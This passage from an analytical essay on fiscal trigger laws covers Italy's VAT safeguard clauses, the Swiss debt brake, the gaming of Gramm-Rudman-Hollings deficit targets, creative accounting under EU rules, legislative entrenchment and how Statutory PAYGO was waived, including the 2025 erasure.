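Italy used tax increases as the penalty. In the summer of 2011, investors were demanding sharply higher interest on Italian government debt, and Silvio Berlusconi's government needed to show that the deficit would fall. It passed a "safeguard clause" that would automatically reduce tax breaks if the government did not find other savings. In December, Mario Monti's government replaced this penalty with an increase in value-added tax (VAT). *Clausole di salvaguardia alla deriva* (Fontana, Montanino and Scaperrotta, 2019) traces three main clauses.

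| Clause enacted | Extra revenue promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | €20 billion a year from 2014 | VAT rose once, from 21% to 22% in October 2013, bringing in €4.2 billion a year. Governments cancelled the rest. |
| 2013 | €10 billion a year from 2017 | Matteo Renzi's government cancelled all of it and borrowed €6.3 billion of the amount. |
| 2014 | €22 billion a year from 2018 | Three governments revised it six times by early 2019. None of the increases happened. |

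The first clause worked better than it appears to in the table. From 2012 to 2014, governments replaced most of the cancelled revenue with other taxes and spending cuts, and the deficit improved by the promised €20 billion. Fontana and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2019, governments instead borrowed to replace an average of 80% of the promised revenue. The clauses should have reduced the deficit by €35.6 billion in those years but reduced it by only €8.4 billion.

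The risk of cancelling probably explains much of this. In 2011 and 2012, a government that dropped the tax increase without replacing it could lose its lenders' confidence. Later, interest rates were much lower and the European Commission allowed Italy larger deficits. Parliament could use the yearly budget to cancel an increase by a simple majority, and no group with a veto wanted VAT to rise.

Governments also learned to promise a larger increase next year in exchange for cancelling this year's. In December 2018, Giuseppe Conte's government cancelled a €12.5 billion increase due in 2019. To satisfy the Commission, it raised the amount due in 2020 from €19.2 billion to €23.1 billion and the amount due in 2021 from €19.6 billion to €28.8 billion. The standard VAT rate would have reached 26.5%. The Commission accepted this, although it had left the clauses out of its forecasts since May 2015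 because it did not expect Italy to apply them. Conte's next government cancelled the 2020 increase, and a pandemic relief decree abolished the remaining increases in May 2020 (Luchena, *La pietra tombale sulle clausole di salvaguardia nel c.d. decreto rilancio*).

The clauses made budgets more misleading, because each government could count revenue from a tax it did not intend to collect. A drafter can limit this by barring official forecasts from including revenue from a penalty before the penalty takes effect.

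### The Swiss debt brake

Switzerland's debt brake is a policy trigger. Its supporters wanted the spending limit itself, and 85% of voters approved it in a referendum in 2001. It has applied to every federal budget since 2003, and Germany later modeled its own debt brake partly on it. The formula is:

*spending ceiling = receipts × k*

*k = trend GDP ÷ actual GDP, both adjusted for inflation*

The government may run a deficit when the economy is below trend (*k* above 1) and must run a surplus when the economy is above trend (*k* below 1). Over a full business cycle, deficits and surpluses should roughly cancel out.

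The Federal Finance Administration's *State Financial Statements 2024* (2025) gives the figures for a recent year, in millions of Swiss francs:

| | Budget for 2024 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary receipts | 82,852 | 83,961 |
| *k* | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| Spending ceiling | 83,349 | 84,465 |
| Ordinary spending | 83,349 | 83,144 |
| Room left under the ceiling | 0 | 1,321 |

Parliament planned to spend exactly as much as the rule allowed. GDP was about 0.6% below its trend, so the government could spend 504 million francs more than it expected to receive. Receipts then came in higher than expected and spending slightly lower, which produced a surplus of 817 million. In a boom with a *k* of 0.98, the rule would have required a surplus of about 1,679 million on the same expected receipts.

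Forecasts are always somewhat wrong, so the government keeps a running record called the compensation account. The balance is a statistic, and ministers cannot spend it. In 2023 ordinary spending was 434 million francs above the ceiling, and the account fell from 20,477 million to 20,043 million. If the account goes below zero, the government must make up the shortfall in later years. If the shortfall exceeds 6% of the previous year's spending, the government must eliminate the excess within three years.

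Under the rule's escape clause, a majority of all members in each chamber can approve extraordinary spending above the ceiling. A second record, the amortization account, tracks this spending. Covid pushed the account from a credit of 4.3 billion francs at the end of 2019 to a shortfall of 26.5 billion three years later. Since February 2023, any room left under the ceiling has gone toward reducing that shortfall, including the 1,321 million from 2024.

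Beljean and Geier argue in *The Swiss Debt Brake* (2013) that the escape clause protects the rule, because without it politicians would have an overwhelming reason to break the rule in a severe crisis. But Switzerland also used the clause to cover the cost of housing refugees from Ukraine, years after the war began. Parliament has also extended the deadline for eliminating the Covid shortfall to 2035, with an option for 2039 (Federal Department of Finance, *Federal debt*, 2026).

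The ceiling still forces decisions. In March 2026, Parliament adopted a package that cuts planned spending by about 1.4 billion francs in 2027 and nearly 2 billion a year from 2028, as the Federal Finance Administration's *Federal finances at a glance* reports. The 2027 budget leaves only 185 million francs of room.

Two differences from the American caps help explain this. The Swiss ceiling changes a little each year, so Parliament does not face a sudden 10% drop. The rule is also in the constitution, so repealing it would take another referendum.

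### Did the debt brake reduce Swiss debt?

Federal debt equaled 28.2% of GDP just before the rule took effect and 19.5% ten years later, according to Beljean and Geier. Even after the pandemic, gross debt in 2024 was 129 billion francs, or only about 16% of GDP.

Paetz and Truger (2015), in *The wrong role model*, attribute much of the fall in Swiss debt relative to GDP to luck. The Swiss economy grew by almost 15% from 2004 to 2008, more than in the previous decade. Interest rates had been falling since the early 1990s, both in countries with budget rules like Switzerland's and in those without. Growth and lower interest rates both reduce debt relative to GDP, whatever the budget rules.

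They also point to a weakness in *k*. Officials estimate trend GDP from actual GDP, so a long slump lowers the estimated trend. Suppose the trend is 100 and actual GDP falls to 97. Then *k* is 1.031, and the government may run a deficit of 3.1% of receipts. If GDP stays at 97 and the estimated trend slips to 98, *k* falls to 1.010 and the government may run a deficit of only 1%. It must cut spending although GDP has not recovered, much as the look-back test can end American unemployment benefits during a slump. In Paetz and Truger's simulations without the 2004 recovery, the rule would have put serious pressure on the budget.

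Beljean and Geier, who worked for the Swiss finance administration, accept that nobody can know what would have happened without the rule. But they note that the government ran large surpluses in the boom of 2005 to 2008, whereas in the 1980s it had spent the extra revenue from good years. They also describe an early failure. When the rule took effect in 2003, there was an unexpected deficit, which the rule required the government to eliminate at once. Parliament thought this neither possible nor sensible, and adopted a gradual path to 2006 that the rule did not provide for.

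Two teams have tried to separate the rule's effect from luck by comparing Switzerland with a "synthetic" version, a weighted mix of countries that resembled it before 2003. Pfeil and Feld (2016), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, estimate that the rule improved the budget balance by an average of 3.6 percentage points over five years. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, find that it lowered debt as a share of GDP. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the method cannot fully remove the effects of a boom that was stronger in Switzerland than in the comparison countries.

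It also cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the preferences of the voters who chose it. An electorate that approves a spending limit by 85% might have elected governments that reduced debt anyway, though broadly the same electorate had watched debt climb through the 1990s. The rule most likely helped people who already wanted lower debt to act on that preference. Salvi and colleagues warned in an earlier version, *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt?* (2018), that differences in culture and political institutions may limit what other countries can copy.

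Critics also question whether lower debt is always worth it. The economist Marius Brülhart told Swissinfo that the rule is the strictest in the world and should be relaxed. A policy trigger that is hard to cancel will keep enforcing a policy even if it was badly chosen.

### Steps, reversals, exemptions and funding

When supporters have the votes for a policy, they should usually write it into the law. A penalty makes sense mainly when they cannot agree on a policy and when cancelling the penalty would hurt everyone involved.

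The first question is whether the consequence should arrive in steps or all at once. Suppose a tax raises $50 billion a year as soon as unemployment reaches 8%. Companies then have $50 billion at stake in whether unemployment is 7.9% or 8.0%. If the tax instead raises $5 billion for every tenth of a point above 7%, it still reaches $50 billion at 8%, but only $5 billion depends on each tenth of a point. Small steps are also harder to rally against. In the game, the parties lose 3 by cancelling, so they would cancel a penalty of 6 but might accept three yearly steps of 2, unless they looked ahead and added them up. Steps suit a problem that grows gradually, but if the harm is sudden, the first step may be too weak to matter.

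If officials can reverse a consequence, false alarms cost less, so the drafter can set a lower threshold. The earlier measure, which cost $10 billion and avoided $40 billion of losses, had a break-even probability of 25%. If officials can recognize a false alarm and stop after spending $2.5 billion, that probability falls to about 8%. But reversing a measure doesn't always undo its effects. Rosso notes that money lost to sequestration is usually gone for good, and a laboratory that dismisses its staff for a year can't simply resume its work. A permanent consequence is easier to justify when the harm it prevents is also permanent.

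Exemptions win votes, but they deepen the cuts to whatever is left. A $60 billion cut is 5% of a $1.2 trillion budget. If legislators exempt three-quarters of that budget, the same cut becomes 20% of the rest, and they are much more likely to cancel it. For fiscal year 2003, an earlier budget rule required $126 billion of cuts from programs that together cost only $31 billion, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Sequesters* (2011). Congress cancelled the cuts. A drafter should calculate how large a percentage cut each exemption leaves for the remaining programs and consider whether legislators would let it happen.

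A consequence that requires the government to act needs money and staff that opponents cannot block later. Russia and China, for example, have blocked the UN's sanctions monitors. Congress can secure the money with a permanent appropriation for whatever the program costs, as it does for Medicare benefits.

Staff and equipment take longer to arrange. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computers could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, some people received more than they had earned at work. A trigger law should fund the computer systems, the draft regulations and a small permanent team from the day it passes, and require a rehearsal every year or two. Otherwise, an agency that has to hire and train inspectors may be unable to start work until nine months into the crisis, if that is how long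 the hiring and training take.

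## How triggers are gamed

Even when the certifier is honest and the consequence has secure funding, opponents of a trigger can change the indicator without changing the condition it measures. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings is an unusually well-documented example because the government published both projected and actual deficits.

### The targets and the cuts

The federal deficit was $212 billion in fiscal year 1985. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set a maximum for each following year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. It left Congress and the president to decide which taxes to raise or programs to cut. If the projected deficit exceeded the maximum, sequestration would cut the excess, half from defense and half from other programs. From 1987, the projection could exceed the maximum by up to $10 billion without triggering the cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls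 in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) lists the exemptions, which included Social Security, Medicaid and food stamps. Sequestration could cut Medicare by at most 1% in 1986 and 2% in later years.

For 1986, the projected deficit was $48.6 billion over the target, but the law limited the first year's cuts to $11.7 billion. Most defense programs lost 4.9% and other unprotected programs lost 4.3%.

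By August 1987 the projected deficit for 1988 exceeded that year's target of $108 billion by $45 billion. Congress raised the target to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The new target for 1989, whose budget Congress would write in an election year, was only $8 billion lower. The targets then fell by $36 billion a year through 1992 and by the last $28 billion in 1993.

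The table compares the deficit targets with the last official projection before the automatic cuts were due and with the actual deficit, in billions of dollars. The figures come from *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (Keith, 2001) and *Budget Policy* (Poterba, Stockman and Schultze, 1994).

| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Projection at the test | Actual deficit | Actual deficit above the target in force |
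|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 220.5 | 221.2 | 49 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 151 | 149.7 | 6 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 164 | 155.1 | 11 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 145.5 | 152.0 | 16 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 116.1 | 220.4 | 120 |

In 1987 the threat of cuts helped produce a deal. On October 20, the day after the stock market crash, President Reagan issued an initial order for the 1988 cuts, which the final order set at $20 billion. A month after the initial order, negotiators agreed on about $30 billion of other savings for 1988, and Congress cancelled the cuts in December.

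Two years later the threat was weaker. President Bush ordered $16.1 billion of cuts for 1990, but most agencies ignored them because they expected Congress to reverse them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law*. In December 1989 Congress replaced Bush's cuts with $4.55 billion of cuts.

The deficit target for 1991 was $64 billion, and meeting it would have taken more than $80 billion of automatic cuts. Congress repeatedly postponed them while it negotiated with Bush, then cancelled them in November 1990 as part of a deal to save almost $500 billion over five years. GAO's *Budget Reconciliation* attributes $137 billion of that to higher revenue and $182 billion to limits on the spending that Congress votes on each year.

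The deal included a replacement law, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, which used sequestration to enforce those spending limits and a "pay-as-you-go" rule requiring Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. Congress was now responsible for how the laws it passed affected the deficit, but no longer for deficit increases caused by a recession. In 1993, when the old law would have required a balanced budget, the deficit was $255 billion.

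### Passing the test without reducing the deficit

Officials tested compliance once a year, in August, using a projection for the fiscal year that began on October 1. They updated the projection in October for new legislation but kept the same economic assumptions. After mid-October, no change in that year's deficit could trigger a cut. Congress could therefore avoid cuts with a low projection in October, even if the deficit turned out to be high by the following September.

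The easiest way to lower a deficit projection was to assume a stronger economy. From 1987 OMB, the president's budget office, made the final estimate, because Congress had needed a new certifier after *Bowsher v. Synar*. Bush's budget for 1991 projected a deficit of $61 billion, just under the target. The Congressional Budget Office projected $131 billion under the same policies. Economic assumptions accounted for $26 billion of the difference, and the cost of protecting deposits at failed savings and loan institutions accounted for $29 billion.

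Congress and the administration also moved payments into the previous fiscal year. The Pentagon shifted a payday from October 1, 1989, to September 29, and the government paid some farm subsidies early. These changes took $4 billion off the 1990 deficit and added it to the 1989 deficit, which no longer counted. The 1987 conference report (reproduced in Budget Counsel, 2017) shows that Congress already knew about this method and was considering a rule against counting such transfers as savings.

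Asset sales had a similar effect. Suppose the government holds a loan that will bring in $10 million a year for ten years, and sells it for $77 million. This year's deficit falls by $77 million, but the deficit in each of the next ten years is $10 million higher, and at 5% interest the government is no better off. In 1987 the government raised about $1.6 billion by selling its shares in the freight railroad Conrail. Under the amended law, also reproduced by Budget Counsel, most asset sales no longer counted as deficit reduction, with exceptions for routine sales and those Congress had already ordered.

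Congress could also take a program out of the deficit calculation by moving it "off budget", although the law still counted the surplus of Social Security, which was formally off budget too. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, reports that Congress claimed $1.7 billion of savings by moving the Postal Service off budget, then another $400 million by making it pay that amount to a part of the government that was still on budget. For the savings and loan rescue, Congress had a specially created agency borrow $30 billion outside the budget. The agency's transfers of that money to the Treasury were expected to reduce the official 1990 deficit by about $13 billion.

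Congress also approved up to $20 billion of rescue spending for the last weeks of fiscal 1989. The test for that year was long past, so the money could not trigger a cut.

*Playing By the Rules* (Chari and Miller, 1991) quotes an estimate by Robert Reischauer, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, that half of the apparent deficit reduction under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law came from one-time savings. Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, said "we're using it as a shield to hide behind".

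Some of the evasion did lasting damage. Chari and Miller write that closing insolvent savings and loan institutions in 1986 would have cost $10 billion to $15 billion. The government delayed, partly because closing them would have made the deficit targets harder to meet. The deficit test counted only the next year's spending, so the delay looked like a saving, but the estimated cost grew to more than $150 billion.

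Gaming does not explain every missed target. In April 1990, the Congressional Budget Office expected a 1990 deficit of $159 billion. Reischauer (1990) told Congress that about a third of the overrun came from new laws and from not fully carrying out the previous year's budget agreement. The rest came from revised estimates, but almost half of those revisions were for problems that his office had foreseen and Congress had chosen not to count.

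### Did the law slow spending?

Supporters of Gramm-Rudman-Hollings argued that missed targets were the wrong measure of success. Mitchell, at the conservative Heritage Foundation, calculated that federal spending had grown by 1.4% a year after inflation since the law passed, compared with 4% a year from 1980 to 1985. His figures included an estimate that spending would rise by 4.8% before inflation in 1990. It rose by 9.6%, partly because of the savings and loan rescue.

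The deficit did fall from 5.3% of national output in 1986 to 2.9% in 1989. Poterba and colleagues attribute more than half of the reduction to growing payroll tax receipts, which owed much to a 1983 Social Security reform. However, Miller (1989) points out in *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings' Hold on Budget Policy* that forecasts from August 1985 already included the Social Security surplus and still showed the deficit reaching $285 billion by 1990 if policies did not change.

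Miller himself compares the actual deficits with those forecast under the budget plan that Congress adopted in August 1985, four months before the law. The forecasts for 1986 to 1988 were $175 billion, $163 billion and $143 billion, and the actual deficits were higher by an average of only $15 billion. Miller credits the law with making Congress carry out its plan. It is hard to know how much of the plan Congress would have carried out anyway, though it had taken no action on it before the law passed.

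Hahm, Kamlet and colleagues (1992), in *The influence of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act on federal budgetary outcomes, 1986-1989*, estimate that the law had reduced spending by $59 billion by 1989. They treat the budget as a negotiation among supporters of different programs. Supporters of programs that faced automatic cuts had a reason to accept a deal, while supporters of exempt programs did not. Consistent with this, spending slowed on programs that faced cuts and, if anything, grew faster on exempt ones.

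Gramm-Rudman-Hollings also led Congress to concentrate savings in the first year, the only one the law tested. Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, used the Congressional Budget Office's twice-yearly revisions to separate the effects of new legislation from those of the economy. Before 1985 and after 1990, when the law was not in force, deficit-reducing laws typically saved more in later years than in the first. Auerbach also found signs that Congress tightened the budget when the economy weakened, as expected from targets that made no allowance for lost tax revenue. That result rests on nine observations and is not statistically significant.

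Reischauer judged in 1990 that the law's main effect had been to restrain new spending programs. This fits the evidence better than calling the law a success or a fraud. Congress found it hard to start expensive programs but could easily disguise the cost of existing ones.

### Biased forecasts

The tricks used against the deficit targets are examples of five general methods: biasing the forecast, reclassifying, shifting the timing, stopping measurement, and staying just under the threshold. Any trigger with a numerical test is vulnerable to at least one of them.

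Governments elsewhere also produce overoptimistic forecasts. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, budget balances turned out worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger among euro countries, which have to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Officials may believe good news too readily rather than deceive deliberately, but a government near a limit has more to gain from an optimistic forecast.

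A drafter can avoid the problem by basing the trigger on the actual result instead of a forecast, but the trigger then acts later. The 1990 deficit was not known until after the fiscal year had ended. A law that then required the missing $120 billion in deficit reduction would have cut spending during the recession that had begun that summer.

If the trigger has to act earlier, an independent body can make the forecast. Chile has panels of outside experts estimate the long-run growth of its economy and the price of copper, its main export. Frankel found no optimistic bias in its official forecasts. An independent body has no motive to skew a forecast, but it can still be wrong. In December 1990 the Congressional Budget Office, which had no target to meet, projected a 1993 deficit that was $85 billion too low.

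The law can also make the government correct past overruns later, as Switzerland's debt brake does. A biased forecast then delays the correction but does not cancel it. However, the required correction can become too large to enforce. Adding the 1990 overrun to the cuts already due for 1991 would have raised them from about $80 billion to about $200 billion. Spreading the correction over six years would have added $20 billion a year, which is more credible but gives a government six years to change the law.

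### Poland's pension transfer

Reclassification changes what the indicator includes. Poland's constitution caps public debt at 60% of GDP, and a statute requires strict budget measures once debt passes 55%. At the end of 2013, debt was a little over 53% of GDP under the Polish definition.

On February 3, 2014, Poland's private pension funds had to transfer 51.5% of their assets, worth about 153 billion zlotys or 9% of GDP, to the state social insurance system. Most of these assets were government bonds, which the government then cancelled. In return, the state took on responsibility for paying the corresponding pensions. Because public debt includes bonds but not promises of future pensions, the official debt ratio had fallen to about 48% by the end of the year.

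The government had a reasonable argument for the transfer. Since 1999 it had sent part of workers' social security contributions to the private funds and borrowed to replace the money, often by selling bonds to those same funds. Cancelling the bonds ended this circular borrowing. But the state still owed the pensions, so its long-term finances improved much less than the debt ratio did.

Poland also lowered two debt thresholds in its spending rule, from 50% and 55% to 43% and 48%, which took back much of the room that the transfer had created. This is a useful model for trigger laws, which can require officials to recalculate a threshold whenever they change the indicator's definition, so that the same real situation still meets the condition. Someone then has to maintain the old series alongside the new one for several years, and the gap between them will not always be constant.

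### Creative accounting under EU rules

Economists can detect some reclassification by comparing two indicators that should move together. If a government borrows to cover its deficit, its debt should rise by roughly the same amount:

*change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment*

The stock-flow adjustment is the change in a government's debt minus its deficit. If a country reports a deficit of €10 billion and its debt rises by €16 billion, the adjustment is €6 billion. It can have innocent causes, such as a fall in the currency that makes foreign debt more expensive. It can also include money that the government paid to a state company and recorded as an investment, even though the company was going to use it to cover losses.

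Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?*, studied these adjustments in 15 EU countries from 1980 to 2003. The EU's fiscal rules took full effect during that period, and the EU enforced the 3% deficit limit more strictly than the 60% debt limit. Von Hagen and Wolff found that under the rules, governments used the adjustments to hide part of their deficits, especially the part caused by a weak economy. They could not identify which individual transactions were gimmicks, but the pattern is hard to explain as coincidence, because legitimate adjustments should not depend on whether a government is struggling to meet the deficit limit.

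Using several indicators makes a trigger harder to game, because spending that a government hides from the deficit often shows up in the debt. But if the law requires all of them to cross their thresholds, opponents can block the trigger by manipulating the easiest one. If any one is enough, opponents have to manipulate them all, but false alarms increase. Two independent indicators that each give a false alarm in 10% of years will together give at least one in 19% of years. A compromise is to require an audit, instead of the full consequence, when the indicators disagree.

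Strict accounting rules can trigger cuts that look unnecessary to anyone reading the published deficit. GAO's *Compliance Report for FY 1988* warned that after Congress stopped counting asset sales, the law could require automatic cuts even if the ordinary accounts showed that the government had met its target. Legislators who vote for such a rule should be ready to defend those cuts.

### Shifted payments

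When a test covers only one year, people are tempted to move costs into the next. The 1990 law reduced this temptation by testing several years together. It also let an overrun in one year trigger cuts in the next. Reischauer (1991) told Congress that the longer horizon had "thwarted the timing shifts" used to meet the old targets.

When budget rules cover a longer period, legislators can still game them by pushing costs past the later end date. In 1997 Congress created the Roth retirement account, which taxes savings when people deposit them and exempts later withdrawals. Auerbach explains that Congress also encouraged people to move savings from older accounts and pay the tax at once. Official estimates therefore showed extra revenue within the budget period, although the change would cost the government more than it raised in the long run. A rolling window, which moves forward each year,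 at least prevents everyone from timing their measures around the same end date.

For an indicator such as unemployment, the equivalent protection is an average over many months, but it reacts slowly. If the rate jumps from 4% to 8% and stays there, a three-month average rises above a 6% threshold in the second month, and a twelve-month average in the seventh. A drafter should therefore use a long average only where somebody can shift the figure from one month to another, which is much easier with government payments than with national unemployment.

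### Missing measurements

In December 2000, Congress avoided automatic cuts simply by ordering the director of OMB to reset the running total for the pay-as-you-go rule to zero. New laws had left a cost of $10.5 billion on that total, enough to trigger the cuts, and the reset erased this record without changing what the laws cost.

Greece shows what can happen when a government supplies the figures that others use to judge it. In the spring of 2009, the government told the European Commission to expect a deficit of 3.7% of GDP that year. A new government raised the estimate to 12.5% in October, and by late 2010 the official figure was 15.4%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had only limited power to inspect the underlying accounts until July 2010, when the EU expanded that power.

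An outside organization therefore needs access to the raw data to measure independently. It also needs funding every year, including the many years when the trigger is dormant and legislators are looking for savings. Its staff may need legal protection. Andreas Georgiou, who led the Greek statistical agency when it corrected the 2009 figures, spent years defending himself in Greek courts.

Missing data should never help the people who want the trigger to stay off. An AI company, for example, may have a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold. The law can name a substitute indicator and treat the condition as met if neither the original figure nor the substitute appears within, say, 60 days. A government shutdown or a computer failure could then trigger the consequence by accident, so this default is safest for consequences that officials can quickly reverse.

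### Staying just under the threshold

The last method is to aim just below the trigger, which requires no false figures. The law set a 1989 deficit target of $136 billion and allowed a $10 billion margin for error before automatic cuts began. Once everyone knew about the margin, they treated $146 billion as the target, and in the fall of 1988 the projected deficit was $145.5 billion.

France met the 3% deficit limit for joining the euro with the help of a payment from the telephone company France Télécom. In 1997 the company paid the state 37.5 billion francs, about 0.5% of GDP, to take over the future pensions of many of its staff. The payment reduced that year's deficit to 3.0% of GDP, but the state would have to pay the pensions over decades.

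Changing the consequence in small steps helps limit gaming, as does adding a second indicator that people cannot control as precisely as the first. Regulators can also look for results bunched on one side of a limit. If 30 companies report results within 1% below the limit and only two within 1% above it, many of the 30 have probably adjusted their activity or their figures. Regulators cannot tell from bunching alone which companies did so, and they may not be able to see bunching at all when there are only a handful of companies or governments.

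A trigger with no margin for error reacts to trivial amounts. In April 1991 Congress exceeded the domestic spending limit by about $2 million, so officials had to calculate and order an automatic cut of $2.4 million across domestic programs that cost around $200 billion a year.

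## How triggers are waived or repealed, and what protects them

Opponents who have the votes can waive a trigger's consequence or repeal the law, so they do not need to manipulate the trigger itself. An ordinary American statute can make waiver or repeal slower or more embarrassing, but it cannot forbid either.

### Can one legislature bind the next?

In 1846 Ohio's legislature "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of a new county, on condition that residents gave land and $5,000 toward public buildings. In 1874 it moved the seat to Youngstown. Canfield's residents sued and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) that each legislature has the same power over such matters as the one before it.

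Lawyers call an attempt to escape this rule "legislative entrenchment." *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) divides an entrenching statute into a policy, such as a ban on bicycles in a park, and a clause that makes repeal harder, such as a two-thirds requirement. The clause must also cover itself, or a later majority could repeal the clause and then the ban.

Posner and Vermeule think Congress should be free to pass laws that bind future Congresses. Lenders might charge a government less interest if a future legislature needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Members of Congress who agree that some military bases must close, but expect to give in when voters protest, could commit themselves in advance. Legislatures already limit their successors in other ways, for example by selling land or signing long contracts.

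Most legal scholars reject Posner and Vermeule's view that one Congress can pass a statute that limits a later one. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who argue that an entrenched statute would work as a constitutional amendment. The Constitution has its own amendment procedure, which requires approval by three-quarters of the states. Posner and Vermeule reply that nothing in the text makes amendment the only way to limit a later Congress.

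Critics also object that later legislators will know more. Posner and Vermeule accept this drawback but would weigh it against the value of commitment in each case. Critics also fear that a temporary majority might ban all future tax increases. Posner and Vermeule reply that such a majority could already ruin the future by giving away the treasury or abolishing the military. That reply is weaker for a trigger law, because its drafters have not yet seen the crisis it is for, and entrenchment would prevent legislators who have seen the crisis from changing the law.

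The dispute may not matter much in practice. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, infers from each chamber's constitutional power to set its own rules that Congress alone decides whether a bill has passed. If a statute required a two-thirds vote for its repeal and a later Congress repealed it by a simple majority, the repeal would stand. Doran distinguishes this kind of binding requirement, or "hard" entrenchment, which is probably impossible in federal law, from "soft" entrenchment, which only makes change more difficult. The Budget Control Act's spending caps were entrenched only in the soft sense, and Congress relaxed them repeatedly.

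Some other legal systems let legislatures protect a law more strongly against repeal. In 1929 the legislature of New South Wales, in Australia, barred itself from abolishing its upper house without a referendum, and required a referendum to repeal that rule as well. A new majority tried to abolish the house without one, and the courts stopped it. They relied on a British statute that required colonial legislatures to follow the procedures in their own laws.

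### How Statutory PAYGO works

In February 2010 Congress revived the pay-as-you-go rule of 1990, which had expired in 2002. The new version, Statutory PAYGO, is a penalty trigger for laws that cut taxes or raise mandatory spending without paying for it. It works in four steps:

1. OMB records the estimated effect of each new law on the deficit, leaving out Social Security and the spending that Congress votes on each year.
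2. It enters the average yearly cost on two running scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten.
3. After each session of Congress, it checks the total for the current budget year on both scorecards.
4. If either shows a net cost, the president must order sequestration within 14 working days. The cut has to match the larger of the two totals.

The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) gives the example of laws that cost $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten. OMB enters the annual averages, $2 billion on the five-year scorecard and $4 billion on the ten-year scorecard, so the first cut is $4 billion, the larger of the two. Averaging makes it harder to hide costs by delaying them. A tax cut that starts in the sixth year and then costs $10 billion a year adds nothing to the five-year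 scorecard, but it adds $5 billion a year to the ten-year scorecard from the start.

The cuts cannot apply to Social Security, Medicaid or most other programs for people on low incomes, and they can reduce Medicare by at most 4%. KFF's *House Reconciliation Bill Could Trigger $500 Billion in Mandatory Medicare Cuts* explains that the Medicare cut would reduce payments to hospitals, doctors, private Medicare insurers and drug plans.

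No president has ever ordered a PAYGO cut. Congress has kept $17.07 trillion of costs off the ten-year scorecard, by the Congressional Research Service's count:

| Method | Net amount, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|
| Exclusions in the 2010 act, mainly for extending existing tax and Medicare policies | $0.36 trillion |
| Declaring the cost an emergency | $2.04 trillion |
| Adding a clause that excludes a particular law | $7.83 trillion |
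| Setting the scorecards to zero | $6.85 trillion |

The total overstates how much new policy was excluded. The largest exclusion, $3.94 trillion for a law enacted in January 2013, was mostly the cost of keeping existing tax cuts.

Legislators can put a one-sentence excluding clause in the same bill that adds to the deficit. This is harder in a reconciliation bill because the clause has no budgetary effect of its own, so under the Byrd rule it could need 60 votes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025) explains. A majority can therefore pass a tax cut with 51 votes but may still need the minority's help to avoid the penalty.

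Forty-one senators can therefore let the cuts happen by blocking a waiver, but they have never done so. In 2017 Congress exempted the Republican tax law from the cuts through a separate act on the same day. Democrats passed a pandemic relief law in March 2021 without any Republican votes, and Congress then postponed the resulting cuts twice and erased them in December 2024. In each case the minority may have disliked the law, but it did not want to share the blame for cutting Medicare. A minority that can block a waiver protects a trigger only if its members prefer the trigger's consequences to a waiver.

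### The 2025 erasure

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a budget law, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that extended and added to the 2017 tax cuts. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cut required under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act at $415 billion for fiscal year 2026 in a letter to members of Congress that August. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) gives a figure of $529 billion.

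| | CBO, August 2025 | OMB, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost counted for the five-year average | $2.1 trillion, 2025–2029 | $2.65 trillion, 2025–2030 |
| Five-year average | $415 billion | $529 billion |
| Cost counted for the ten-year average | $3.4 trillion, 2025–2034 | $4.44 trillion, 2025–2035 |
| Ten-year average | $339 billion | $444 billion |

Most of the $114 billion difference comes from an extra year. OMB has to add the cost of the year in progress to the first year of the scorecard, so its five-year average contains six years of costs divided by five. The extra year, 2030, added $374 billion to the total, or about $75 billion to the average. The other $39 billion or so comes from OMB's higher estimates for the years both offices covered. OMB also counted every other law of 2025, but together those added less than $1 billion a year.

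The administration disputed the method while applying it. Most of the 2017 tax cuts would have expired without the July law, so PAYGO counts their extension as a new cost. In its report, the Office of Management and Budget argued that a fairer comparison would assume they continued, which would have put the July law on the five-year scorecard as a saving of $15 billion a year instead of a cost of $528 billion. A drafter should therefore write the baseline into the statute, since changing it can matter more than any dispute over estimates.

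The government could not have cut anything close to the required $415 billion. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that 4% of Medicare was $45 billion, which left $370 billion to come from other programs, but after exemptions those had only about $120 billion to cut. If OMB had cancelled all of it, the total would have been about $165 billion, or 40% of the requirement. That would have meant closing whole programs, which legislators who wanted to avoid a tax increase or a spending cut elsewhere were never going to prefer.

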